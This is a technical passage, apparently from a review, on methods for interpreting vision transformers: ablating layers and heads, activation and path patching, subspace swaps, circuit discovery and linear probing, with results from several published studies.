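The coarsest intervention skips an entire attention layer. The block's first update equation becomes $z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1}$, and the tokens pass to the MLP unchanged. This is zero ablation of all heads in the layer on all tokens, so it has the same drawback as other zero ablations.

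### What removal does to vision transformers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) carried out the first systematic layer removals in ViTs in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They used four models (Base and Large, with patches of 16 or 32 pixels), each in three versions trained on about 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then trained further on ImageNet. They skipped one attention layer, one MLP or one whole block at a time, without retraining. Except in the first block, no single removal lowered ImageNet accuracy substantially. Large models and models trained on the smallest dataset were the least affected.

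They then removed several layers at once, always keeping the first block, and tested 25 random selections for each number of layers. Accuracy declined gradually. Removing attention layers did more damage than removing the same number of MLPs, although an MLP has twice as many weights. This agrees in direction with the small direct effects of CLIP's MLPs. It is stronger evidence because skipping an MLP also removes what it adds to patch tokens, which later heads can use. However, the study always replaced the removed outputs with zero, so part of the difference between attention and MLPs could come from how far each layer's average output is from zero.

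Bhojanapalli and colleagues also ran an early form of attention knockout. In a ViT-B/16, they blocked all attention between patches, leaving only attention to and from the class token. Accuracy fell only a little when they did this in the last few blocks, but a lot when they did it in the first few. Apparently, the exchange of information between patches matters most in the early blocks, and by the last few the class token can get enough information from the patches directly.

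Another 2021 paper, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, removed a share of the features entering each block instead of whole layers. A ViT-L tolerated the loss of up to 25% of them. Dropping features from the last layer's patch tokens has no effect, but the architecture guarantees this whatever those tokens contain.

Single heads matter even less than single layers, and removing some of them can improve performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* ablated each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP and tested how well the model found the right image for a caption among the 1,000 image–text pairs of a validation set. The score was mean recall, the average of how often the right image came first, in the top five and in the top ten. The unmodified model scored 79.9. Removing head 6 in layer 11 raised the score the most, to 81.1, and the next four best ablations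 reached 80.7 or 80.8.

This result is limited evidence about the heads because the method only reduces each head's attention to patches and doesn't remove the head. It multiplies the attention weights on patches by 0.1, then rescales each row to sum to 1. If a token gives 90% of its attention to patches and 10% to the class token, patches still receive 47% afterwards. If the initial share is 99%, they keep 91%. The method therefore barely affects heads that attend almost entirely to patches, so a small change in recall is weak evidence about their role.

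The second is selection, since the best of 144 results on 1,000 pairs will look good partly by chance. When the researchers ablated all the heads that had individually seemed harmful, recall rose by 2.6 points on the data used to select them and by 1.5 points on a separate test set, so the improvement is real but selection inflated it.

Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, ablated single heads in a ViT trained on synthetic spectrograms, which plot sound frequency against time. Each image contained a chirp, a tone that changes in pitch, along with irrelevant matter such as axis labels, titles and colour bars. The model had to predict when the chirp started and its first and last frequencies. Bahador set the query, key and value weights of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in squared error. On average, the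 error rose by 0.11% for heads in layers 1 to 3 and by 0.34% for heads in layer 6.

Bahador takes this threefold difference as a sign that deeper heads matter more for the task. But both numbers are tiny, so the model performed almost as well without any one of these heads, including those in layer 6 whose attention maps picked out only the chirp. As Bahador acknowledges, removing early heads may have had little effect because they detect unimportant features or because other heads can compensate for their removal. Removing one head at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

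### Why a small drop does not mean an idle component

If two heads write the same information and either is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, but removing both takes away the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review mainly of work on language models, concludes that a head's importance in such cases depends on which other heads are present.

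Removing a component can also change what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. They observed this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Two later papers, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), study the same subject.

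Comparing a head's direct and total effects can reveal compensation. Suppose a head directly contributes 2 units to the score for "dog", but removing it lowers that score by only 0.5. If we ignore the final normalisation, the contributions of later components must have risen by 1.5 units in total. If a second head had duplicated the first, its output would not change when the first was removed. Recording every later component's contribution with and without the ablation therefore distinguishes duplication from compensation.

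Compensation can happen without a backup component. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs tend to reduce the score of the model's leading answer. For example, earlier components might raise the score for "dog" to 4, with 2 units coming from one head, and a late MLP might then subtract half of whatever it receives. The final score would be 2 with the head and 1 without it. No other component takes over the head's work, but removing the head lowers the score by only half of its direct contribution because the MLP has less to subtract.

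The gap between second-order and total effects in CLIP's layer 9 is some evidence of compensation in vision transformers too. Part of that gap may instead arise because the two interventions cover different paths.

Zero ablation is more accurate on a network trained with dropout. Dropout sets some outputs to zero during training, so zero ablation doesn't give the network unfamiliar input. But, as Li and Janson point out, dropout also encourages the network to spread a computation over many components. This makes the computation harder to locate.

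### Removing groups of heads

Ablating many heads together can reveal effects that ablating one head at a time misses. The clearest demonstrations come from vision-language models. In the two studies below, all the ablated heads are again in the language model, not the image encoder, so the results are evidence only about the method.

Kim and colleagues asked ten such models to name the main object in a photograph. They blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time and measured the change in the score of the correct word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. They then ablated random groups of heads many times over and fitted a linear model to the results:

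$$\hat\pi(x) = x^\top\theta + b$$

The vector x has an entry for every head, 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The score π is scaled to equal 0 with all heads ablated and 1 with none ablated. A head's coefficient θ estimates its average contribution over many states of the other heads. These simple models explained more than 77% of the variance in the score, on average, in all ten vision-language models.

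To check the ranking, Kim and colleagues counted how many of the top heads they had to restore, starting from none, for the score to exceed 0.8. They also counted how many of the top heads they had to remove from the intact model for the score to fall below 0.2. Both counts were lower with their ranking than with random selection, ranking by attention weight or ranking by single ablations. But they had to remove many more heads than they had to restore, and the gap widened with model size.

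This gap is good evidence that the heads are redundant, meaning that the remaining heads can make up for much of what a removed group contributed. If the heads' contributions simply added up, the scores from restoring a group and from removing that same group would sum to 1. A group that brings the score to 0.8 on its own would leave 0.2 when removed, and the two counts would match. The good linear fit suggests that many heads each contribute a small share, which would be a second reason why single ablations had so little effect.

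In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used two tasks, naming the objects in an image and giving the coordinates of a box around one of them. They stopped later tokens from attending to the object's image tokens, either in one layer at a time or in groups of four neighbouring layers. Blocking attention in groups of layers had the larger effect, especially on naming, so the models appear to collect information about the object over several layers.

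They also copied each head's activity from an image with the object into a run without it, and ranked the heads by how much this restored the answer. They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked. Box accuracy fell much faster than when they removed the same number from the bottom. So a task can depend on a fairly small set of heads, even though Kim and colleagues found that single heads had small effects.

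### Why a large drop does not locate a property

Ablating a component can destroy the model's ability to count even if the count was not stored there. The model may fail because the ablation produces unfamiliar input, as in the example with 5 plus or minus 1. Even with a well-chosen replacement, there are several other possible explanations.

Removing a component may hurt performance because the component provides something that every task needs. Skipping the first block of a ViT does far more damage than skipping any other, but that isn't evidence that the first block stores information about particular classes, such as dog breeds. Later blocks learned to use its output, and without it they receive tokens in a form they cannot use.

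A component may also carry information that another component produced, like the head in the red-spot example, or it may control where later heads attend. In the second case, its output contains nothing about the number of objects, but removing it makes the count fail because later heads collect information from the wrong patches.

Zero ablation can also lower accuracy through layer normalisation, even when the component carries no information about the image. Suppose a component writes the same vector of length 40 for every image, at right angles to the rest of the token, which has length 30. The whole token has length 50. Zero ablation reduces that length to 30, so normalisation makes everything else on the token about 67% larger than before, and accuracy may fall sharply. Mean ablation would have no effect here, because it replaces the constant vector with itself.

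Finally, accuracy may drop because the removal damaged something the property depends on. A model that can no longer tell objects from background will also fail at counting them, so a fall in counting accuracy doesn't show whether the removal disrupted counting itself or the ability to separate objects from background.

### Controls

The most basic control is to ablate random components, which shows how much damage any ablation of that size would do. The random components should match the original ones in number, layer and the length of the change, meaning the distance between the normal output and its replacement. Otherwise a head that writes long vectors will seem special only because removing it disturbs the tokens more. If no other head writes vectors of similar length, one can instead add a random vector of matching length to the same tokens.

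Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared restricting attention to nearby patches with a matched control that blocked the same number of patch pairs at random. Random blocking did more damage in most models, though one large model trained only on the smallest dataset was an exception. The number of blocked connections cannot explain this difference, so short-range attention matters more than long-range attention in most of these models.

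Schaumlöffel and colleagues made a similar comparison with image tokens. In LLaVA-7B, they replaced the tokens that overlapped the object, about 8% of the total, with an average token. Box accuracy fell from 35.3% to 5.9%, and naming accuracy from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left box accuracy at 35.1% and naming accuracy at 56.6%. Their control for heads is weaker because they took the comparison heads from the bottom of the ranking, and so selected them for having almost no effect. Random heads from the same layers, matched for the length of their outputs, would have been a harder test.

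A second control is to test the same model on several unrelated tasks. If removing a head impairs counting, the model should also be tested on naming the objects, their colours and their positions. Even if only counting is impaired, the head may not be specific to counting, because a difficult task may fail first under any kind of damage. Finding another head whose removal impairs naming but not counting would be stronger evidence.

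Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing the heads that mattered most for naming objects also made the model worse at drawing boxes around them. They infer that the model identifies an object before it locates it. That is plausible, but general damage to the language model could produce the same pattern. Testing a third task that doesn't involve the object would help rule this out.

The effect of ablating harmful heads in CLIP also depends on the test data. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* used 1,000 captioned photographs to search for heads to ablate. On a different retrieval benchmark, ablating those heads raised the share of captions for which the right image ranked first from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for non-natural images. At least some of the heads were evidently harmful only for photographs.

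The third control is a dose-response curve, which shows how the effect grows with the amount removed. One can increase the number of components, as in the cumulative removals above, or weaken one component gradually. With μ for its average output, the weakened output is

$$A_\alpha(x) = \mu + \alpha\,\big(A(x)-\mu\big)$$

The component is intact at α = 1 and mean-ablated at α = 0. In the example with 5 plus or minus 1, halving the deviation (α = 0.5) lowers the model's probability for the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.82. Accuracy stays perfect until α reaches 0, so the curve should show scores or probabilities as well as accuracy. If the deviation carries the property, the decline should be smooth. A sudden collapse may mean that the input to later layers has become unfamiliar, although a later component with a sharp threshold could also cause it.

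The formula also allows negative values of α. At α = −1, outputs of 4 become 6 and outputs of 6 become 4. If the head carries the property, the model should predict it in exactly the images that lack it. Damage to the model alone would be unlikely to reverse its predictions so consistently.

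## What does activation patching show that removal does not?

Activation patching can narrow down what a component's output contributes, while ablation can show only that the output matters. Patching replaces the component's output on one image with its output on another. If the two images differ only in how many objects they show, the patch changes only what the component carries about that difference.

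Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations hold several facts, such as that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation disturbs all of them. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, because the two sentences share the rest. But patching cannot find a component that does the same thing on both inputs, even if the model would fail without it.

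### The protocol

Researchers call the input with the answer of interest "clean" and the other input "corrupted", although the corrupted input can be an ordinary picture.

1. Choose a clean image with answer r (three objects) and a corrupted image with answer r′ (two objects) that are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Run the model on the clean image and store the activations at every site of interest.
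3. Run the model on the corrupted image and record its output.
4. Run it on the corrupted image again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the stored one. Let all later components work with the result.
5. Calculate how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other sites, and average over many pairs of images.

The usual measure for step 5 is the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives to the two answers, LD = logit(r) − logit(r′). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it with the two unpatched runs:

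$$\text{patching score} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer's lead. Suppose "three" leads "two" by 3 units on the clean image and trails it by 2 on the corrupted one. If "three" leads by 1 after the patch, the score is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The model's answer has changed to "three", so accuracy alone would make this look like a complete restoration.

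Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer. On a corrupted image, this probability may already be close to zero, so such a component has little room to lower it. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, however, the logit difference can rise while a third class overtakes both answers being compared, so recording the predicted class is also useful.

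### Necessary or sufficient?

The protocol above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. The reverse is also possible: copying corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions "denoising" and "noising", and show with a small example that they can give opposite results.

Suppose heads A and B both output 1 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component combines their outputs. If that component computes A AND B, it outputs 1 only when both heads do, but if it computes A OR B, one head is enough.

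| Run | Output if A AND B | Output if A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A from the corrupted run | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A and B from the corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A from the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A and B from the clean run | 1 | 1 |

Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a head is necessary. This detects both heads in the AND case, but neither in the OR case unless they are patched together. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the answer, and detects both heads in the OR case but neither in the AND case. Patching one head at a time in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements. Both occur in real models, where a head that needs an earlier head's output resembles an AND, and the backup components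 behind self-repair resemble an OR.

"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything the two images have in common. A component can also be sufficient without computing the information it carries. In the earlier model, an MLP in block 5 detects a red spot and a head in block 9 moves the result to the class token. Patching the MLP's output from an image with the spot into a run on an image without it restores the full score. Patching in the head's output does too, because that output already carries the MLP's result from the clean run. Both components get a patching score of 1, although only the MLP detects the spot.

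### Finding two images that match

Replacing one name in a sentence with another of the same length leaves every other word in its place, but photographs have no comparable edit. It is hard to find one photograph of two dogs and another of three on the same lawn in the same light. Even in such a pair, a dog that covers patch 40 in one photograph may cover patches 54 and 55 in the other, so swapping token 40 replaces dog with grass. Copying a token to a different position doesn't solve this, because it can still carry information about its old position. Patching only the class token avoids the alignment problem but can't locate information that is still in the patch tokens.

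One remedy is to use synthetic images. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) placed simple coloured shapes on a white background so that each shape lay inside a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or inside exactly four patches of 16 by 16. They could then swap one object's tokens without touching another's. However, the results describe a model trained further on such images, in which every object fits the patch grid and the background is empty. A model might use other components for a cluttered photograph.

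A second approach is to edit real photographs. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) paired ImageNet photographs with copies in which a segmentation model had cut out the main object and an inpainting model had filled the hole with plausible background. All other patches stay the same, so the pairs align. But the object's colour, shape, size and position all disappear together, and patching cannot separate them. The method also hides any use of the background. If a classifier recognises a boat partly by the water, the components that detect water behave nearly the same in both runs and receive scores near zero. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, since they are looking for the route from the object to the class, but their circuits may leave out evidence the model relies on. They also made pairs by printing a word on a photograph, which changes one known thing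 but works only for properties that can be pasted onto a picture.

Adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens needs no second picture, but like zero ablation, it gives the model unfamiliar input. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps in language models. In GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16 when noise had corrupted the sentence. With word swaps that peak was hardly visible, and across group sizes the noise peak was two to five times higher. In the smaller GPT-2, a head known to help with a task seemed to harm it under noise. They don't conclude that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks word swaps gave the sharper peak. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the amount of noise also matters, because with slightly less of it the model may recover the right answer, leaving nothing to restore. All this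 evidence comes from text, but there is no obvious reason why noise would be more reliable on image patches.

Finally, one can swap activations between ordinary photographs of two classes, such as a dog and a deer. Both inputs are natural and have a definite answer, as Zhang and Nanda recommend for text, but the photographs differ in nearly everything. Averaging over many pairs removes random differences, such as which side the animal stands on, but not differences that correlate with the class. If deer mostly stand in forests, a component that encodes only "forest" will appear to encode "deer".

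### Same or different

Lepori and colleagues made the most detailed use of patching to study how a vision transformer handles a relation between objects. They used 16 shapes and 16 colours, which gives 256 possible objects. In the simpler task, the model classifies whether two objects match in both shape and colour. In the harder task, it classifies whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or neither does. They trained several ViT-B models on 6,400 images per task.

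| Starting model | Images in original training (millions) | Two objects, test accuracy (%) | Two pairs, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| No earlier training | – | 80.5 | 50.1 |

Lepori and colleagues first measured where the heads attend. In CLIP, attention from an object's patches to other patches of the same object peaked in layer 3 (counting from 0). Attention to the other object of the pair peaked in layer 6 in the simpler task. In the harder task, it peaked in layer 5, followed by attention between the two pairs. After layer 6, nearly all attention from object patches went to the background. Lepori and colleagues call the early part a perceptual stage, in which the model builds a description of each object, and the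 later part a relational stage, in which it compares them. DINOv2 showed a similar pattern, while DINO and MAE mixed the two kinds of attention throughout.

Attention only shows where information could flow, so they turned to patching. Swapping all of an object's tokens would change its colour and its shape together. To change one of them, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that looks for a part of the vector space that holds a single property. It learns a rotation R of the token vector and a mask m of zeros and ones that selects some of the rotated coordinates. The patched token takes the selected coordinates from the source image and keeps the rest from the base image:

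$$x' = R^\top\big(m \odot Rx_{source} + (1-m)\odot Rx_{base}\big)$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only R and m, so that the swap changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts.

The choice of image pairs rules out the possibility that patching merely copies the source image's answer. For example, a base image might have two stars, one red and one blue, so the right answer is "different". The experiment turns the red star blue by taking the colour from a blue object in a source image whose answer is also "different". If the model's answer then changes to "same", it cannot have come from the source image.

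In CLIP's early layers, swapping coordinates could change colour without affecting shape, and shape without affecting colour. Control swaps, which took the coordinates from the wrong object in the source image, succeeded no more often than chance. From layer 5 onwards, the proper swaps did no better. The model may have stopped using the separate descriptions of the objects by then, or colour and shape may no longer lie in separate parts of the space, in which case this kind of swap would fail even if the model still used both. In the simpler task, attention between the objects peaks only in layer 6, so peak attention is evidently not a reliable sign of when the comparison happens.

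Lepori and colleagues then inserted colours and shapes that the model had never seen. They gave both objects the same new vector, which should change "different" to "same", or gave each a different one, which should do the reverse. Sums of two real vectors worked best, and averages worked less well. Vectors with each coordinate drawn separately from its usual range had limited success, and purely random ones had none. So the comparison works without memorising the 256 objects, but only on vectors that resemble real ones.

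In the harder task, the model has to form a judgement about each pair before it can compare the pairs. From about layer 5 to the end, a linear probe could read this judgement almost perfectly from the pair's tokens. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair reliably reversed the judgement at layer 5, but not later. Adding the direction that agreed with the pair's actual relation changed little. The counting study by Huang and Chang found a similar gap between what a probe could read and what the model used.

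Imposing the two stages during training also improved accuracy. A ViT trained from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations reached 76.5% on new images in the simpler task. Adding a training objective that kept colour and shape apart raised this to 94.6%, and adding one that pushed attention into the two-stage pattern instead raised it to 93.9%. In the harder task, either objective alone left the model at or near chance, but both together brought it to 94.1%. These results are good evidence that the two stages are an effective way to solve the task, but they are weaker evidence than the swaps about how CLIP solves it.

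The support is mixed on images other than the drawings. On 1,024 rendered images of solid objects on a table, the CLIP model trained on flat shapes scored 93.9%, with the same attention peaks. DINOv2 also kept its two stages but scored 48.0%, which is chance level. All the swaps exchange parts of whole tokens in the residual stream, so they locate the information by layer and token. Lepori and colleagues note that it is still unknown which heads or MLPs put it there.

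### Can a swap succeed for the wrong reason?

DAS searches for a subspace that changes the answer, and it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how this can happen when a subspace mixes two directions in the activations. The first varies with the property but has no effect on later computation, while the second affects the output but is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on real inputs. Patching the mixed subspace can carry the property from the first direction into the second and so change the answer.

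An example with two coordinates shows this. Suppose the first is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, and has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for every real image, and the model answers "red" whenever it is clearly above 0. A red image then has the vector (1, 0) and a blue image has (−1, 0). Suppose we patch only the part along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the red image into the blue one. The two images differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal, so the patch adds (1, 1), and the blue image's vector becomes (0, 1). The model answers "red", although no real red object produces that answer through the second coordinate.

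Makelov and colleagues found cases of this kind in language models, including in factual recall tasks. An MLP's hidden layer has many dimensions in which they can arise. In a ViT-B, $W_2$ reduces the layer's 3,072 values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also fit it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Neither side rejects subspace patching. Makelov and colleagues present a case in which it works, but they ask for further evidence that the model normally uses the subspace.

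Lepori and colleagues refer to the dispute and apply DAS only to the residual stream, which they describe as best practice. This helps because the residual stream has no large set of directions that cannot affect later components. But neither this restriction nor the control with the wrong source object rules out dormant directions. In the two-coordinate example, the swap also works only with a red source, because the inert direction does carry the colour. A better check is to swap the entire vector, which in this example gives the blue image the vector (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. If swapping a subspace changes the answer but swapping the full vector does not, the subspace is suspect. For the same-different task, one could swap all of an object's tokens between images in which the two objects differ only in colour.

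### From sites to connections

Ordinary patching cannot distinguish the component that detects the red spot from the head that moves the result, because a patched activation affects everything after it. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can patch the path from A to B by subtracting A's clean contribution from B's input and adding A's corrupted one, while every other component still receives A's clean contribution.

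In the red-spot model, patching the path from the MLP to the head changes the score completely, but patching the path from the MLP straight to the classifier has no effect, so the MLP acts only through the head. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this with a case in which one component, A, affects the output directly and another, B, only strengthens or weakens A's signal. Patching whole components can give the same result in both cases, but patching individual paths distinguishes them.

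The number of paths grows with the square of the number of components, so testing them all is slow. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections.

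The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line, and can be far off when the change is curved. In the earlier example with head outputs of 4 and 6, the probability of "present" falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when the head output drops from 6 to 4. The estimate from the gradient at 6 is a fall of only 0.27, because the curve is nearly flat there. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs.

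### Circuits in vision transformers

A circuit is a set of components or connections that can reproduce some behaviour of the model on its own. Three recent studies have looked for the circuits a ViT uses to recognise individual ImageNet classes, each using a different unit as the building block of a circuit.

Żukowska and colleagues look for connections, or edges, between heads, MLPs, the input and the output. To limit the number of edges, they treat all heads in a layer as one receiver but as separate senders, which gives a ViT-B about 2,000 edges. They replace the activation each edge carries, one edge at a time, with its value from the inpainted image. If the score of the target class relative to its competitors hardly changes, they remove the edge permanently and test the next one on the reduced model. They measure faithfulness as the accuracy on images of the target class when only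 the remaining edges carry clean activations.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied image-to-text heads, look for links between features of sparse autoencoders. They fitted an SAE to the residual stream after each layer. For a feature u and a feature d in the next layer, the importance of the link is

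$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m\ \nabla_u d\ (u-u')$$

Here m is the target class's score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The formula estimates how much u affects the class score through d alone. Starting from the k most important features in the last layer, they work backwards and keep the k features in each layer with the strongest links to those already chosen. They also correct the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs. Faithfulness is the share of m that the circuit C preserves, where G is the full set of features and ∅ is the empty circuit:

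$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, uses single activations as nodes, such as one MLP neuron or the whole query vector of one head. There are 74,160 nodes in a DeiT-III B/16, a supervised ViT. Zhang trains a mask to choose which nodes to keep, with a penalty for each node kept, instead of scoring edges. The other nodes are replaced with their averages. Zhang measures faithfulness by how well the circuit agrees with the full model, including its mistakes, on whether an image shows the class. The measure is Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

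| Study | Size of circuit | Faithfulness | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues | Under 10% of edges in a supervised ViT-B | Near-perfect accuracy on the class | EAP-IG needs about ten times as many edges; EAP does little better than random removal |
| Kim and colleagues | k features per layer, with scores averaged over a range of k | 94.1% in a supervised ViT, 85.1% in DINOv2, 82.3% in CLIP | 30.2%, 27.5% and 27.0% for random features; 64.9%, 58.9% and 50.7% for the plain gradient method |
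| Zhang | 15.0% of nodes on average, after trimming to a common κ | Agreement on about 90% of images before trimming | At most 67.9% for random circuits of equal size |

The circuit sizes are not comparable, because 10% of the edges is about 200 connections between large components, while 15% of Zhang's nodes is about 11,000 activations. Zhang's test is also stricter. It uses equal numbers of images with and without the target class, which penalises a circuit that pushes every image towards that class. Żukowska and colleagues measure accuracy only on images that show the class, so such a circuit would do well.

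Averaging out most of a model shortens the vectors, which can cause the same trouble with layer normalisation as zero ablation. To prevent this, Zhang never lets a normalisation divide by less than it does in the full model. Without that rule, average κ for the trained circuits fell from 0.78 to 0.63.

None of these methods finds a single definitive circuit for a class. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with other images of the same class, pairs of circuits shared 60 to 80% of their edges. They take this as a sign that several overlapping routes can do the same job. The search itself could also produce these differences. If either of two heads is enough, as in the OR case above, the procedure discards whichever edge it tests first and must then keep the other. *APP* (2025), a paper on circuit discovery in language models, adds that automated pruning can miss components that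 lower the score of the right answer.

The circuits of Żukowska and colleagues identify heads and MLPs but not what passes between them, while those of Kim and colleagues show the content. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contains features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8 and the apple variety from layer 9. But these circuits connect one state of the residual stream to the next and skip the attention and MLP layers between, so they don't identify which component turned "green" and "round" into "Granny Smith". Many strong links join features with nearly the same direction, which suggests that the residual stream simply carried the feature forward.

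Żukowska and colleagues tested some of their circuits by using them to protect CLIP from being misled by printed words. They found the edges through which a printed word misleads the model, and removed the direction associated with the text from the outputs of the sending components. With large printed words, the share of images that the model classified as the printed word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Because they had chosen the strength of the intervention to reduce this share by about 90%, the change in accuracy on images without text is more informative. It fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The intervention for words printed along the border lowered it more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection.

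Zhang tested the circuits independently of the procedure that found them. Zhang deleted 70% of the model's weights, which damaged some classes far more than others, and then restored only the deleted weights that connected nodes in one class's circuit. Across 100 classes, this recovered 93% of the total log-probability lost. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, recovered at most 42%. Accuracy on the American alligator, the worst-affected class, had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in its own circuit returned it to 92%.

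## What does a linear probe on a component measure?

A linear probe needs only recorded activations and a label for each image, whereas patching needs matched images and a model output to measure. Researchers can therefore use a probe at any site of any encoder, including DINO and MAE models, which come without a classifier. However, a probe tests only whether a property is decodable at that site. Even that result depends on how the researcher builds the probe, and some common choices favour one component over another.

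### Fitting the probe

Let $h_i$ be the vector recorded for image i, and $y_i$ the image's label. The probe turns the vector into a probability for each class, $p(\cdot\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. Training looks for the W and b that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert_F^2 \;+\; C\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(y_i\mid h_i)$$

while the encoder stays frozen. The sum is small when the probe gives the right labels a high probability. The other term penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training images, and C sets the balance between the two. The score is the accuracy on new images.

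*Norm or Direction?* (2026), a study of Vision Mamba (a different architecture that also processes images as tokens), uses a different objective. It sets the targets Y to +1 for the right class and −1 for all others and minimises squared error, which has the exact solution $W^*=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$, where the rows of X are the recorded vectors. Its probe classifies single tokens, and only those whose vectors are among the longest 5, 10 or 20% in the image, so its accuracies are not comparable with those of a probe that classifies one vector per image.

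A site in a ViT-B/16 holds 197 vectors, so the researcher must choose which to use as h. Common options are the class token, the average of all patch tokens, and a single patch token, which a later section covers. Averaging dilutes anything that only a few patches hold. If four of the 196 patches show a bird's beak, they make up 2% of the average. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares such global readouts with local ones that pool only the patches around the object that determines the answer. It edits images by changing either that object or only the background. The global readouts changed little with the object and a lot with the background, and the local readouts did the opposite.

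Many researchers standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the weight penalty discourages the probe from using coordinates that vary little. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one with a standard deviation of 1 to have the same influence, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large.

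The penalty also depends on the width of the site. Suppose one coordinate carries the property and the probe gives it weight w, for a penalty of w²/2. If the site held four copies of that coordinate, the probe could give each a weight of w/4 and make the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty. The penalty can therefore be weaker at a wider site, even with C fixed. A wider site also gives the probe more weights to fit, which is a disadvantage when there are few training images. For a task with 345 classes, a probe on a ViT-L's residual stream has about 350,000 weights, and one on its MLP neurons has 1.4 million.

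### Eight sites in fifteen models

Odonnat and colleagues made the largest comparison of sites inside a vision transformer, with nearly 90,000 probing evaluations. They tested 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, from four families (supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2), on 18 image classification datasets ranging from flowers and pets to quick drawings and microscope images of cells. At each of the eight sites per block, they averaged the patch tokens, leaving out the class token, then standardised the result and fitted the logistic probe above with C = 1.

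They measured every site (block ℓ, module m) against the usual choice, the residual stream after the last block:

$$g(\ell,m)=\mathrm{acc}(\ell,m)-\mathrm{acc}(\text{last},\mathrm{RC2})$$

The largest value of g over all blocks and modules is the best possible gain for a given model and dataset. It reached up to 10 points. For each of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, they recorded which module gave this best result:

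| Module | Best in (% of 270 pairs) |
|---|---|
| First normalisation (LN1) | 6.3 |
| Attention output (MHA) | 7.4 |
| First residual sum (RC1) | 3.7 |
| Second normalisation (LN2) | 9.3 |
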